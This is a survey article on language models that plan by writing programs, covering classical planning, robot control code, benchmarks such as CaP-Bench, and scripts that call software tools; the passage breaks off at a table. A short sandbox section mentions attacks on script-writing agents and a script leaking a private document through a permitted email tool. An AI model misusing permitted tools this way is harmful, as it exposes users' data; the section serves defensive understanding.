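# Programmatic Planning with Language Models: Plans Written as Executable Programs

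## What it means for a plan to be a program

In programmatic planning, a language model (a neural network that generates text and computer code) plans by writing a program that produces the actions when it runs. In the more familiar alternatives, the model writes out every action itself, or chooses one action at a time and looks at the result before choosing the next. Researchers have applied programmatic planning to robots, to software agents (systems that operate other software on a user's behalf) and to classical planning, an old branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. The basic vocabulary comes from classical planning.

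### The Spanner task

In the Spanner domain, a benchmark from the International Planning Competition, a worker walks down a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners along the way and tightens nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version as its example. The worker, Bob, starts in the shed, and the path runs through location1 and then location2 to the gate. One spanner (spanner2) is at location1, the other (spanner1) is at location2, and two loose nuts are at the gate.

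A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "Bob is at the shed" or "nut1 is loose". Anything missing from the set counts as false. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that both nuts are tight, wherever Bob ends up.

An *action* has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. To tighten nut1 with spanner1, Bob has to be where the nut is and has to be carrying the spanner, the spanner must be usable, and the nut must be loose. Afterwards the nut is tight and the spanner is useless. In symbols, if the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

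s′ = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds, with every action's preconditions true when its turn comes. For Bob it has seven steps:

```
walk(shed, location1)
pickup(spanner2)
walk(location1, location2)
pickup(spanner1)
walk(location2, gate)
tighten(nut1, spanner1)
tighten(nut2, spanner2)
```

Most of this order is forced. If Bob leaves location1 without spanner2, he can never go back for it, and one nut will stay loose.

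The standard notation for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. As Jiménez, Segovia-Aguas and Jonsson explain in *A review of generalized planning* (2019), PDDL splits a problem into two parts. The *domain* part holds what a whole family of problems has in common, mainly the kinds of fact and the kinds of action. The other part describes a single *task*: its objects, its starting state and its goal. Walking, in the domain part, looks like this (question marks mark variables):

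```
(:action walk
  :parameters (?from - location ?to - location ?m - man)
  :precondition (and (at ?m ?from) (link ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?m ?from)) (at ?m ?to)))
```

The seven-step plan solves Bob's task and hardly any other. Add a third nut and a third spanner and it leaves a nut loose. A short loop handles any number:

```
here = the worker's location
repeat:
    for each usable spanner lying at here:
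        pick it up
    if no link leads onward from here:
        stop repeating
    walk along the link
    here = the worker's new location
for each loose nut:
    s = a usable spanner the worker is carrying
    tighten the nut with s
```

With k places between the shed and the gate, m spanners and n nuts, the loop produces k + 1 walks, m pickups and n tightenings. Bob's plan therefore has 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 actions. With twenty places, thirty spanners and twenty-five nuts, the same dozen lines produce a plan of 21 + 30 + 25 = 76 actions. Five of those pickups are unnecessary because the worker takes every spanner he finds, so the plan is valid but not the shortest.

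A *generalized plan* is a single program meant to output a valid plan for every task in a domain. Jiménez and colleagues define running it on one task as producing an ordinary sequence of actions, and they call the generalized plan a solution if, for every task in the set, the sequence it produces solves that task.

### What a program adds to a list of actions

A *program-plan* is a model-written program that, when run, outputs or carries out the actions that should reach the goal. The Spanner loop could do either. Everything about the task is known beforehand, so a computer can run the loop to the end and output all 76 actions before any of them is carried out. Alternatively, "walk" and "pick up" can be functions that drive a robot while the program runs. The functions a program may call form its *interface*, which can include functions that read sensors as well as functions that act.

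A fixed list of actions stops working when a plan has to rely on sensors. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) gives the example of chopping down a tree of unknown thickness, somewhere between 1 and 10 units. Each chop removes one unit, and chopping is impossible once the tree is down. A plan of five chops would leave a tree of thickness eight standing, and it would fail at the fourth chop on a tree of thickness three, so no fixed number works for every tree. A loop that chops, checks whether the tree is still up, and repeats if it is will work for all of them. This plan is correct by a criterion from a 1996 paper by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, which requires that the run lead to a state where the goal holds from every starting state the agent considers possible.

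That criterion is harder to apply when actions are unreliable. In one of Belle's variants, each chop fails one time in ten. The loop still counts as correct, but only in the weak sense that some run of it fells the tree. In another variant, the tree has a 0.2 probability of being metal, which chopping doesn't affect. The loop can then fell the tree with probability 0.8, and otherwise it runs forever.

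Jiménez and colleagues also describe what other programming constructs contribute. A branch selects what to do next according to the current state. A plan built only from branches can grow exponentially with the number of possible observations, and adding loops often compresses it. Variables allow one line to refer to whichever object currently fits a description. In the Spanner loop, s stands for a different spanner on each pass, and without it the program would have to mention spanner1 and spanner2 by name. Procedure calls let one program reuse another. For instance, a program that sorts a list of any length can repeatedly call a smaller program that finds the minimum.

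Programs can also fail in more ways than lists can. According to the same review, a run can loop forever, reach an action whose preconditions don't hold, finish without achieving the goal, or reach a state for which the program has no next action. Whether a program avoids these failures depends on assumptions about the tasks. The Spanner loop, for example, works only if the path is a single line and there are at least as many spanners as nuts. PDDL cannot specify which tasks a domain should include, and such conditions are usually in the code that generates the test problems.

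Stein and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6-Sol write a solver for Spanner. Its 99 lines follow the same strategy as the loop above but handle edge cases differently. On a circular path, the loop would send Bob round forever, while the solver uses a counter to end the walk after a fixed number of steps. With too few spanners, the loop gets stuck looking for a value for s. The solver skips the nut and returns a plan that leaves it loose, with no error message, which is arguably worse but does harm only if someone gives the solver such a task.

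### Where the boundary runs

Language models write several other things that look like program-plans. They can be distinguished by what determines the next action during the task. In a program-plan, code that the model wrote determines the next action.

A plan in words can have exactly the same content as a program. Stein and colleagues, for example, summarise the Spanner strategy in three English sentences that a person could easily follow. But a person or model has to turn each sentence into actions, and might do it differently next time. In their robotics survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2025) give this lack of precision and executability as the reason for using code instead. They credit Code as Policies, in which a model writes robot programs from supplied functions, with establishing the approach. A written skill guide is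 a plan in words saved for reuse, such as a page on filing an expense claim that an agent reads before it starts. If the guide comes with a script and the agent runs it, the script is a program-plan but the prose around it is not.

A single tool call, such as pickup(spanner2), is executable, but the model then uses the result to choose the next call. Any looping or branching happens through these successive choices and is not written out in any text. As Song and colleagues describe it, the robot system SayCan worked roughly this way, with a language model selecting from a set of ready-made skills.

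Some code computes an answer and takes no action. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, mention work in which programs help models with mathematical reasoning. A program that works out a sum just prints a number. The Spanner solver also only computes and prints, but it prints a list of actions for Bob to carry out. The difference is what the output is for, and it can be small. A program that calculates the best hour for a meeting gives an answer, while one that outputs the booking request is a program-plan.

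A reward function is further from being a plan. It is code that scores behaviour while a robot or a game-playing system learns by trial and error. Once trained, the system chooses its actions without running the reward code.

Three cases are harder.

A script with no branches, such as seven calls in a row for Bob's seven steps, is still a program-plan, though a very plain one. Excluding such scripts would make the definition depend on how much branching the interface handles inside its actions. Jiménez and colleagues give the example of a six-action sequence, "unstack, put-down" done three times, that takes apart a tower of two, three or four blocks. It works for all three heights because the branching is inside the actions, which have *conditional effects*, meaning that what each action does depends on the state.

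A PDDL file contains the actions, the starting state and the goal, but no order in which to do anything, so it is not a program-plan. A separate program, the planner, has to find the sequence. Jiménez and colleagues use a broader definition and count a planner together with a domain description as a "non-specified" generalized plan, which is very general but inefficient because the planner has to run again for every task. That seems fair for the two together, but when a language model has written only the PDDL, the planner still chooses every action.

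A **heuristic function** estimates how far a state is from the goal, and a search uses the estimates to decide which states to try first. For Spanner, one could add up the loose nuts, the spanners still on the ground and the walks left to the gate. This sum is 7 at the start, which is the exact distance to the goal. After the first walk it is 6, and then picking up spanner2 and walking on without it both lower it to 5. A search that walks on will reach a dead end and have to back up. A heuristic by itself therefore isn't a program-plan, because the search still has to choose between these moves to produce the plan.

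A heuristic can come close to being a program if it is good enough to leave the search very little to decide. In *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Francès, Corrêa and colleagues found that several domains have compact heuristics that lead a greedy search (one that keeps moving to the most promising next state) to the goal in polynomial time on every task.

### Before language models

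The idea of making plans more like programs is about as old as automated planning for robots. At the Stanford Research Institute, a planner called STRIPS produced lists of actions for a mobile robot, such as going through door D1 from room R1 to room R2 and pushing BOX1 back through D1 into R1. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a procedure for reusing such plans with other boxes and rooms. It gives every occurrence of a name its own variable, redoes the proofs that each action's preconditions hold, and ties variables together where the proofs require it. Using the same variable for every occurrence of a name doesn't work well. Some names have to stay, for instance if one of the actions can only push things out of R2. A shared variable can also make the plan too narrow. In the example, R1 is both where the robot starts and where the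 box ends up, but nothing in the plan requires these to be the same room.

They stored the result in a table recording which facts each step needed and which earlier step supplied them. During execution, a supervisor program searched this table backwards from the goal to find the latest step from which the rest of the plan could still succeed. This let the robot skip steps that had become unnecessary or repeat ones that had failed, sometimes with a different door or box. The stored plan had variables but no loops. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, also from 1972, the same three researchers wrote that work so far had focused on "simple" plans, meaning linear sequences of actions for one robot with one goal in an unchanging world.

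Loops made planning much harder because a planner had to show that a plan worked however many times the loop ran. Most research on the problem relied heavily on theorem proving. Levesque's *Planning with Loops* (2005) separated generating candidate plans from verifying them. By 2019, when Jiménez and colleagues reviewed the field, generalized plans took many forms, including programs, finite-state controllers and formal grammars. Some algorithms searched directly for a plan that covered all the example tasks, and others solved one task and then generalized the solution. Silver and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 a PDDL domain with a couple of example tasks and had it write the general solver in Python.

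Language models now write four main kinds of program for planning, and each poses a different problem for the *check*, the procedure that decides whether a program has succeeded. A robot script may run to its last line while the cup is still on the floor, so someone has to decide which camera, simulator or person to trust. A script that calls software tools may send a message to the wrong colleague even though every call returns normally. Passing a handful of small tasks doesn't show that a general solver works on all the others. When code guides a search, the planner can test each plan against the PDDL description, but the search may not finish in time, and the description may not match what people wanted.

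## Programs that control robots through supplied functions

Most robot programs written by language models are short and call functions that engineers supply for finding objects and moving the arm. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed that Codex, an OpenAI model trained to complete code, could write such programs from a few examples, with no training on robots.

### From a command to a running program

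The prompt starts with import lines, which tell the model what functions exist. A few example commands follow, each written as a code comment with the matching code underneath. The new command goes at the end as one more comment, and the model continues the text as it would continue any unfinished file. For a robot at a table with blocks and bowls, a shortened prompt could look like this:

```
from utils import parse_obj, put_first_on_second

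# place the green cube in the yellow dish.
put_first_on_second('green cube', 'yellow dish')

# stack the blocks in the empty bowl.
```

The model then writes something close to this (variable names shortened):

```
bowl = parse_obj('empty bowl')
blocks = parse_obj('blocks')
stack_objs_in_order([bowl] + blocks)
```

The function parse_obj turns a description into the names of objects in the scene by calling the model again with a different prompt. For "the left most block", for example, the model writes code that looks up every block's position and picks the one with the smallest x-coordinate.

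Nobody has defined stack_objs_in_order. The system scans the generated code for functions that don't exist and asks the model, with a prompt specialised for writing functions, to supply each one:

```
def stack_objs_in_order(names):
    for i in range(len(names) - 1):
        put_first_on_second(names[i + 1], names[i])
```

It then scans the new function the same way, and repeats this until every name is defined. Here it can stop immediately, because put_first_on_second is one of the supplied functions. If the scene contains an empty blue bowl, a red block and a green block, the list is [blue bowl, red block, green block] and the loop runs twice, putting the red block on the bowl and then the green block on the red one. On the real robot, each call lowers a suction gripper until it touches the object, switches the suction on, and releases the object at the target.

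Before running anything, the system rejects code that contains import statements, names starting with a double underscore, or calls to Python's exec and eval. These checks limit what the code can access, but they don't assess whether the plan makes sense.

The model wrote better code when it could call functions that didn't exist yet and define them later. The larger Codex model solved 95% of 37 robotics-themed coding problems this way, compared with 81% when it had to write everything in one piece. The smaller Codex model improved only slightly, from 54% to 57%. The programs could also react to what the robot saw. When told to move a block right in 5 cm steps for as long as it was to the left of a bowl, the model wrote a loop that checked the block's position before every step, although its prompt contained no loops of that kind.

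### Code against plans in words

The main alternative in 2022 was to have the model write a list of steps in words and match each step to a skill the robot already had. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", the plan might be "pick up the can, move a bit right, put it down". This works only if the robot has a skill for moving a bit to the right. A program can instead read the gripper's position and add 10 cm to one coordinate.

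In a simulator, Liang and colleagues compared code with plans written in words, running 50 trials per task. On multi-step tasks such as putting blocks in matching bowls, code succeeded 97.2% of the time and plans in words 86.4% when the prompt had covered similar commands and objects. With new commands and objects, the rates fell to 80.0% and 64.0%. The planner that used words couldn't attempt tasks that needed precise geometry, such as placing blocks along a diagonal line. Code succeeded in 62% to 89% of trials on these tasks, depending on how unfamiliar the command was.

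They also tested the reasoning without a robot, using 51 questions about which object or position fits a description. The model got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% when it reasoned step by step in words, and 98% when it wrote code. The step-by-step answers mostly failed on numerical calculations, which Python does reliably. These results come from 2022 models, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest, but the pattern seems to have lasted. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found that code beats plans in words where a task involves numbers, geometry, control flow or search.

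Singh and colleagues' *ProgPrompt*, also from 2022, applied a similar idea to household chores. Its prompt listed the available actions as imports and the objects in the scene as a Python list, followed by example chores written as functions. Its main addition was the assertion, a line that checks a condition before the next action, with a recovery action to run if the condition is false. For instance, before the robot opens the fridge, the program can check that the robot is close to it and, if not, send the robot to find it. An assertion resembles a precondition in PDDL, except that the language model writes it and adds the recovery action. In a simulated home, these programs succeeded more often than plans the model wrote in words. But a program can only recover from problems its assertions cover, and only if the robot can observe the conditions they check.

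### What the interface leaves out

A program can do only what its interface allows, a limit Liang and colleagues already described. None of their perception functions could report whether a path was "bumpy", so no program could respond to bumpiness, and programs could adjust only a few settings on each movement. The system also assumed that every command was feasible.

The effect is clearest in tasks that involve contact, such as pushing a plug into a socket. Position commands alone are a poor fit for this, because the position estimate is always slightly wrong. If an arm behaves like a spring, the force from a small misalignment is roughly

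force = stiffness × displacement

With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a 3 mm error produces a sideways force of 6 newtons, which could easily jam the plug. At 200 newtons per metre, the force is 0.6 newtons, and the plug has a better chance of sliding into place. GenCHiP, a 2024 system by Burns and colleagues, let generated programs set this stiffness. According to Li and colleagues, this ability, together with estimates of the objects' positions, made the programs more than three times as successful on the precise contact steps of one benchmark and four times as successful on another. The interfaces used for comparison had no stiffness setting, so the gain came largely from a control that better-written programs could not have replaced.

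Some agents can now extend the interface themselves. Li and colleagues describe ELEVATE, in which a coding agent (a model that writes, runs and edits code on its own) programs a four-legged robot with an arm. When the program keeps failing because the robot lacks a movement it needs, the agent sets up training for a new movement controller in simulation and adds the controller to the program. ELEVATE reached at least 98.4% success on five tasks where agents with a fixed set of controllers failed, though it was allowed more computation.

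### Taking the ready-made functions away

Supplied functions also make it difficult to tell how much of a robot's success is due to the model. If put_first_on_second already handles seeing, grasping and releasing, the program has little left to get wrong. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, measured this by giving models less and less help. (Their example of a human-made shortcut in earlier work is stack_objs_in_order, which is unlucky, since in *Code as Policies* the model wrote that one.)

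CaP-Bench has seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking two cubes, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, re-stacking cubes, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. The evaluation covered 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 100 trials per task in each of eight tiers. In the four single-turn tiers, the model writes one program and gets no feedback on the result. In the multi-turn tiers, it gets feedback and can write more code, but the scene is not reset.

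| Tier | Turns | Functions | Information for the model or its program |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | One | Ready-made | Exact object positions from the simulator |
| S2 | One | Ready-made | Positions estimated from camera data |
| S3 | One | Basic | Camera data, with examples of how to use each function |
| S4 | One | Basic | Camera data, no examples |
| M1 | Several | Ready-made | Printed output and error messages |
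| M2 | Several | Ready-made | Output and errors, plus raw camera images |
| M3 | Several | Ready-made | Output and errors, plus changes between images described in words |
| M4 | Several | Basic | As M3, with usage examples |

With ready-made functions, a program can pick up a red cube in about four lines: it asks for a grasp position, opens the gripper, moves to that position, and closes the gripper. With basic functions, the program has to take a picture, find the cube's pixels, request possible grasps from the depth data, choose one, convert it from the camera's coordinates to the room's, calculate the joint angles, and then move. Each conversion can introduce a mistake, and Fu and colleagues saw models occasionally make such mistakes even in standard geometry routines.

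Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4. Crashes account for only part of the fall, so some programs must have run normally and still failed at the task. No model's first attempt in the hardest tier matched programs written by people, which averaged 88.5% in the single-turn tiers. The comparison rather favors the human programs, because seven of the paper's authors, all with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote them and revised them until they worked. That took a few hours for the simple cube tasks and two to three weeks each for inserting the peg and handing over an object.

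Basic functions also have the advantage of letting a model write its own search method, which a ready-made function for finding objects would fix in advance. For the spill task, a model wrote a program that prompted a vision model to point at the "brown spill", then searched for a "stain" if that failed, and then for "brown liquid".

In the multi-turn tiers, printed output and error messages improved results over a single attempt for most models. A program can print the cube's estimated height, for example, and try again if the cube is still on the table. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone, and Fu and colleagues suspect this is because models get too little training on code and pictures of physical tasks together. Results were best when a separate vision model compared the images from before and after each turn and described in words what had changed. Gemini 3 Pro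 wrote all the descriptions, including a verdict on whether the task was finished, so part of the gain may have come from weaker coding models getting advice from a stronger one. The experiment didn't try other models in this role.

With this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic functions than it had in a single attempt with ready-made ones. Fu and colleagues then built a system that added nine helper functions collected from earlier successful programs and had several models propose code in parallel. It averaged 68.3% over the seven tasks and matched or beat the human programs on four of them. It never inserted the peg and completed the two-arm handover 20% of the time.

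Training can also improve the programs a weak model writes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, wrote stacking programs that opened the gripper over the target cube without having picked anything up. Fu and colleagues trained it in simulation, with ready-made functions and exact positions, by rewarding programs that succeeded. On a real arm, its stacking successes rose from 3 to 19 in 25 trials, compared with 21 for the human-written program.

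### A terminal in place of a function library

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, October 2026) reported 99.0% on CaP-Bench with almost no purpose-built functions. It used Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, running Claude Opus 5. The agent gets a terminal on the robot's computer and access to ROS 2, the standard software through which many robots expose their sensors and motors. It also gets documentation, a description of the robot, and a few starter scripts, such as one that saves a camera image. The prompt contains the task and instructions to identify the robot, complete the task and verify the result in the agent's own way.

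Sensor readings arrive as files, which the agent can open or process with code. To locate a nut and two pegs, for instance, it wrote a program that kept the points in a depth image lying between two heights, grouped them into objects, and converted pixels to metres with the formula

offset = (pixel − image centre) × depth / focal length

With the camera's focal length of about 579 pixels, a point 100 pixels from the centre and 1.1 metres away is 100 × 1.1 / 579 ≈ 0.19 metres to the side. The agent wrote its own measuring code like this in 96.8% of episodes on CaP-Bench and a second benchmark, and its own code for sending motion commands in 95.9%. In about half of the episodes, its programs used sensor readings to adjust or stop a movement. One program pulled a drawer open in short bursts and stopped if the drawer no longer moved or if the gap between the fingers fell below 8 mm, which would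 mean the handle had slipped out.

| CaP-Bench task | Human programs | Best system in CaP-X | OpenRUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lift | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Cube stack | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Spill wipe | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg insertion | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Cube re-stack | 47% | 89% | 100% |
| Two-arm lift | 94% | 74% | 99% |
| Two-arm handover | 91% | 20% | 94% |
| Average | 82.6% | 68.3% | 99.0% |

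Re-stacking, which CaP-X ran only in the multi-turn tiers, lowers the human average here. Without re-stacking, the human programs average 88.5% and OpenRUA averages 98.8%.

Chu and colleagues attribute the jump on peg insertion to force sensing. Earlier interfaces didn't provide force readings, which their agent used in its insertion program. This wider interface is probably not the whole explanation, since people reached 80% on the same task with the functions in CaP-X. The newer model surely matters too, as does the agent's ability to take hundreds of turns on one task while simulated time stands still.

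The same set-up scored lower on other benchmarks. It reached 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' positions or the instruction in household tasks for a robot arm. On RoboCasa365, where a robot moves around a kitchen, it completed 61.1% of single-step tasks and under 30% of multi-step ones. All of these results come from simulation, which provides cleaner sensor data than a real robot would.

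### Whether functions stand in for ability

Based on CaP-X and OpenRUA, Li and colleagues suggest that supplied functions compensate for ability the model lacks, and that a model that can write the missing functions itself needs fewer of them. Results from different models using the same interface are consistent with this. On the multi-step tasks of LIBERO-PRO, OpenRUA succeeded 24.0% of the time with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, 72.5% with Opus 5 and 75.0% with Claude Fable 5.1.

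Successive versions of one model line can also differ a great deal. *ASPIRE* (2026), which studies agents that write and debug robot programs, includes a few tasks run with several models from 50 starting positions each. When placing a book under a cabinet shelf, Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, Opus 5 succeeded 2% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 68% of the time. When putting a mug in a microwave, Opus 5 succeeded 16% of the time. It gripped the mug by the rim, so it had to lay the mug on its side, and the handle then jammed the door. Opus 5.5 held the mug by the handle, slid it in upright and succeeded 96% of the time. These are selected case studies, so they probably overstate the average rate of progress.

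*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tests the idea more directly by giving models of different strength the same kind of help. It has 250 reusable skills and 100 altered tasks from LIBERO-PRO. The agent either has only native controls, which move, turn, open and close the gripper, or must act through skills chosen for the task. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 11% with native controls to 63% with skills, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each gained about 20 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the four on native controls, fell from 92% to 61%.

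With skills, all four had success rates between 61% and 64%, which suggests that the skills limited performance. GPT-5.6-Sol's success ranged from 36% to 77% across five different sets of skills. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its native controls and choose when to use skills, its success recovered to 85%, and it used 14% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than with native controls alone. For this model, the skills mainly reduced token use but somewhat lowered success.

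The benchmark supports the idea only loosely for programs, because many of its skills are trained robot policies (neural networks that turn images directly into movements) or pages of written advice, and its agents mostly act one step at a time. Claude Opus 5's result is also odd. Its gain of about 20 points implies a success rate of roughly 40% to 45% on native controls, but it reached 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO when it could write its own programs in OpenRUA. The two studies used different mixes of altered tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that even a strong model depends on its interface, and that writing and running programs may help it more than having a library of skills.

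## Programs that call software tools

A software agent acts through *tools*, functions that might search a mailbox, update a customer record or book a room. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024 so that any agent can find and call them in the same way. While robot programs often fail because their interface lacks something they need, software agents more often have too many tools. The descriptions and results of hundreds of tools fill the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can read at once.

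### One call at a time, or one script

Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes the usual design, in which the model outputs a special marker, then a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, then a closing marker. The message is normally in JSON, a common data format. The software around the model pauses it, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues and may make another call.

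Suppose a manager wants to know which of 20 employees spent more than $5,000 on travel, and each expense report is 2,000 tokens long. With structured calls, 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 tokens of reports enter the model's input. If the model requests the reports one at a time, it has to process the earlier ones again at every turn, which adds up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens. (Providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed.) Alternatively, the model can write one script:

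```
over = []
for person in team:
    report = get_expenses(person)
    if report["travel_total"] > 5000:
        over.append((person, report["travel_total"]))
print(over)
```

The script still makes 20 calls, but only the printed list goes back to the model. If three people are over the limit, the list is a few dozen tokens long.

The model also no longer reads the reports. One employee's total might be 0 because the receipts are still waiting for approval, as a comment in the report explains. The script leaves this person out and finishes without an error, whereas a model that read the report might have noticed the comment. The script could print a warning for every total of 0, but only if the model included that check before seeing any data.

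### From CodeAct to commercial products

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, compared how well 17 models called tools using Python code, JSON and text in a fixed format. In their code-based system, CodeAct, every action is a piece of Python code, and the model sees the output or error message before writing the next piece. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, the best model, a version of GPT-4, succeeded 74.4% of the time with code, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns per task. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. On a simpler test with one call per action, code was best for only 8, which suggests that much of its advantage came from combining calls.

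Commercial versions followed in late 2025. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced Code Mode in September. It converts the descriptions of MCP tools into a programming interface and gives the model a single tool, which runs code. Varda and Pai think this works because models have seen huge amounts of real code in training, but few examples of tool calls, most of them artificial. In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post about applying the technique to the company's whole API, Carey writes that the code "acts as a compact plan". By March 2026 code mode was on by default in the company's portals for MCP tools, according to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

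Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, makes a similar case. The largest reduction it reports, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes from loading only the tool descriptions a task needs, which an agent could also do without writing scripts. An example closer to the expense reports is copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting into a customer database. Without a script, the text passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. Having a script copy it directly can also protect privacy, since the model doesn't have to see the data. In the same month, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* announced programmatic tool calling. LiteLLM's *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling* explains that the scripts run in a container, an isolated software environment.

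OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* specifies a more restricted environment. Each program runs in a fresh, isolated copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The program can use loops and conditions and call tools in parallel. It has no direct network access, general-purpose file system or console. It cannot use Node.js (the usual system for running JavaScript outside a browser), install packages, start other processes or keep JavaScript state for the next program. It can reach external systems only through tools enabled in the request, and it returns output through two functions, text(...) and image(...).

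In OpenAI's example, a program calls two functions at the same time, one for a product's stock and one for the demand for it. The program pauses while the developer's application runs both functions, and resumes when it receives the results. There are 42 units available and 31 requested, so the program returns a short record that includes a shortage of max(31 − 42, 0) = 0. For each tool, the developer decides whether the model may call it directly, from a program, or in both ways.

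### What a sandbox can prevent

Developers run generated scripts in restricted environments like these, called *sandboxes*, because usually nobody reads a script before it runs. Cloudflare's sandbox, which also uses V8, blocks internet access and starts in a few milliseconds, so every script can have a new one. Software outside the sandbox adds the keys for outside services to each call, so the script never holds a key and can't leak one. Anthropic adds that sandboxes need resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't require.

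A sandbox does little to prevent harmful use of the tools it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a script allowed to send email can send a private document to the wrong person. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues carried out several attacks on script-writing agents without breaking out of the sandbox, and concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that change data or need approval. It also advises developers to check arguments and permissions on every call, including calls from programs that OpenAI hosts.

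### When scripts do better

OpenAI also recommends direct calls when one call is enough or when each result should influence what the model does next. Independent comparisons from 2026 mostly fit this advice. They also show that a model has to know what a tool will return before it can write code that uses the result.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, ran three open models on 119 tasks with 42 simulated tools, including looking up linked records and adding up invoices. The scripts used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than structured calls. Their success depended heavily on whether the tool descriptions included the format of the return value, such as the names of its fields:

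| Model | Structured calls | Scripts, return format given | Scripts, no return format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

The improvement for Gemma in the middle column is small enough to be due to chance. Without the return format, both Gemma and Nemotron did worse with scripts than with structured calls. In the expense example, a model making structured calls would get the field name, "travel_total", from the first report. A model writing the whole script in advance would have to guess it, and guessing "total_travel" would probably crash the script. Real tools don't always describe their return format. In the sample interface in Varda and Pai's post, every return value has the type "any". Rai wrote the format descriptions by hand and refined them on practice tasks from the same 21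 templates, so automatically generated ones may help less.

Scripts have a clearer advantage when there are many tools. In a small test with ten tasks and 2,000 tools, the tool descriptions alone overflowed Qwen's context window, so structured calls couldn't work. With scripts and a search function for finding tools, Qwen completed nine of the ten tasks.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 14 commercial models. Scripts matched or beat structured calls for 11 of them, but scored slightly lower on average across all 14 (77.0% against 78.6%). Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, often wrote the characters "\n" instead of a line break, which crashed any script longer than one line. Without these three, scripts average 82.3% and structured calls 78.0%. The tools only returned the arguments they were given, so the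 test measured whether models write correct calls, not whether they use the results well.

Patel and colleagues also tested tasks that need many independent calls. Claude Sonnet 5 reliably made up to 70 structured calls at once, but its success rate fell to zero at 100 calls, while scripts still succeeded every time. GPT-5.6-Sol did not have this problem with 100 structured calls, so the limit does not apply to all models.

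Restricting coding agents to running code seems to affect cost more than success. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, limited Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI to a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points from those with the agents' usual tools. Compared with the cheapest alternative, the code-only version cost 25% less for Claude Code on computation tasks and 20% less for Codex on repairs to existing software. Cost did not differ significantly for Codex on computation tasks or Claude Code on repairs, though Claude Code's repairs cost 14% more on average with the code-only version.

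Felendler and colleagues compared scripts with step-by-step tool calls, using real MCP tools with GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1. Scripts saved time and tokens at similar quality on most tasks, but did worse on some that combined three sets of tools. These failures typically came from a mistake in the overall program, such as a missing branch, that an agent working step by step could have corrected. Step-by-step calls also sometimes did better on open-ended work with text, such as summarising Wikipedia or Reddit pages. These are older models, but it is hard to write a condition in advance that tests whether a page is interesting.

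### Programs that call a model

A script can leave such judgments to a language model by calling it as a function. For the expense reports, the script could ask a model to read each report separately and mention anything unusual. The calls would still process 40,000 tokens in total, but each would process only 2,000.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use this approach for very long inputs. Their system stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model initially receives only basic information about the input, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that reads parts of the text, splits it up and calls a model on the pieces, often in a loop. After each piece of code runs, the main model receives a shortened version of the printed output and can write more code, until it stores its answer in a variable called Final. Strictly speaking,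 this code computes an answer and is not a program-plan, but it organises model calls as a tool-calling script organises tool calls.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini read the pieces. The comparison includes OpenCode, a coding agent that also used GPT-5 and received the input as a file:

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | OpenCode with a file | Recursive model |
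|---|---|---|---|---|
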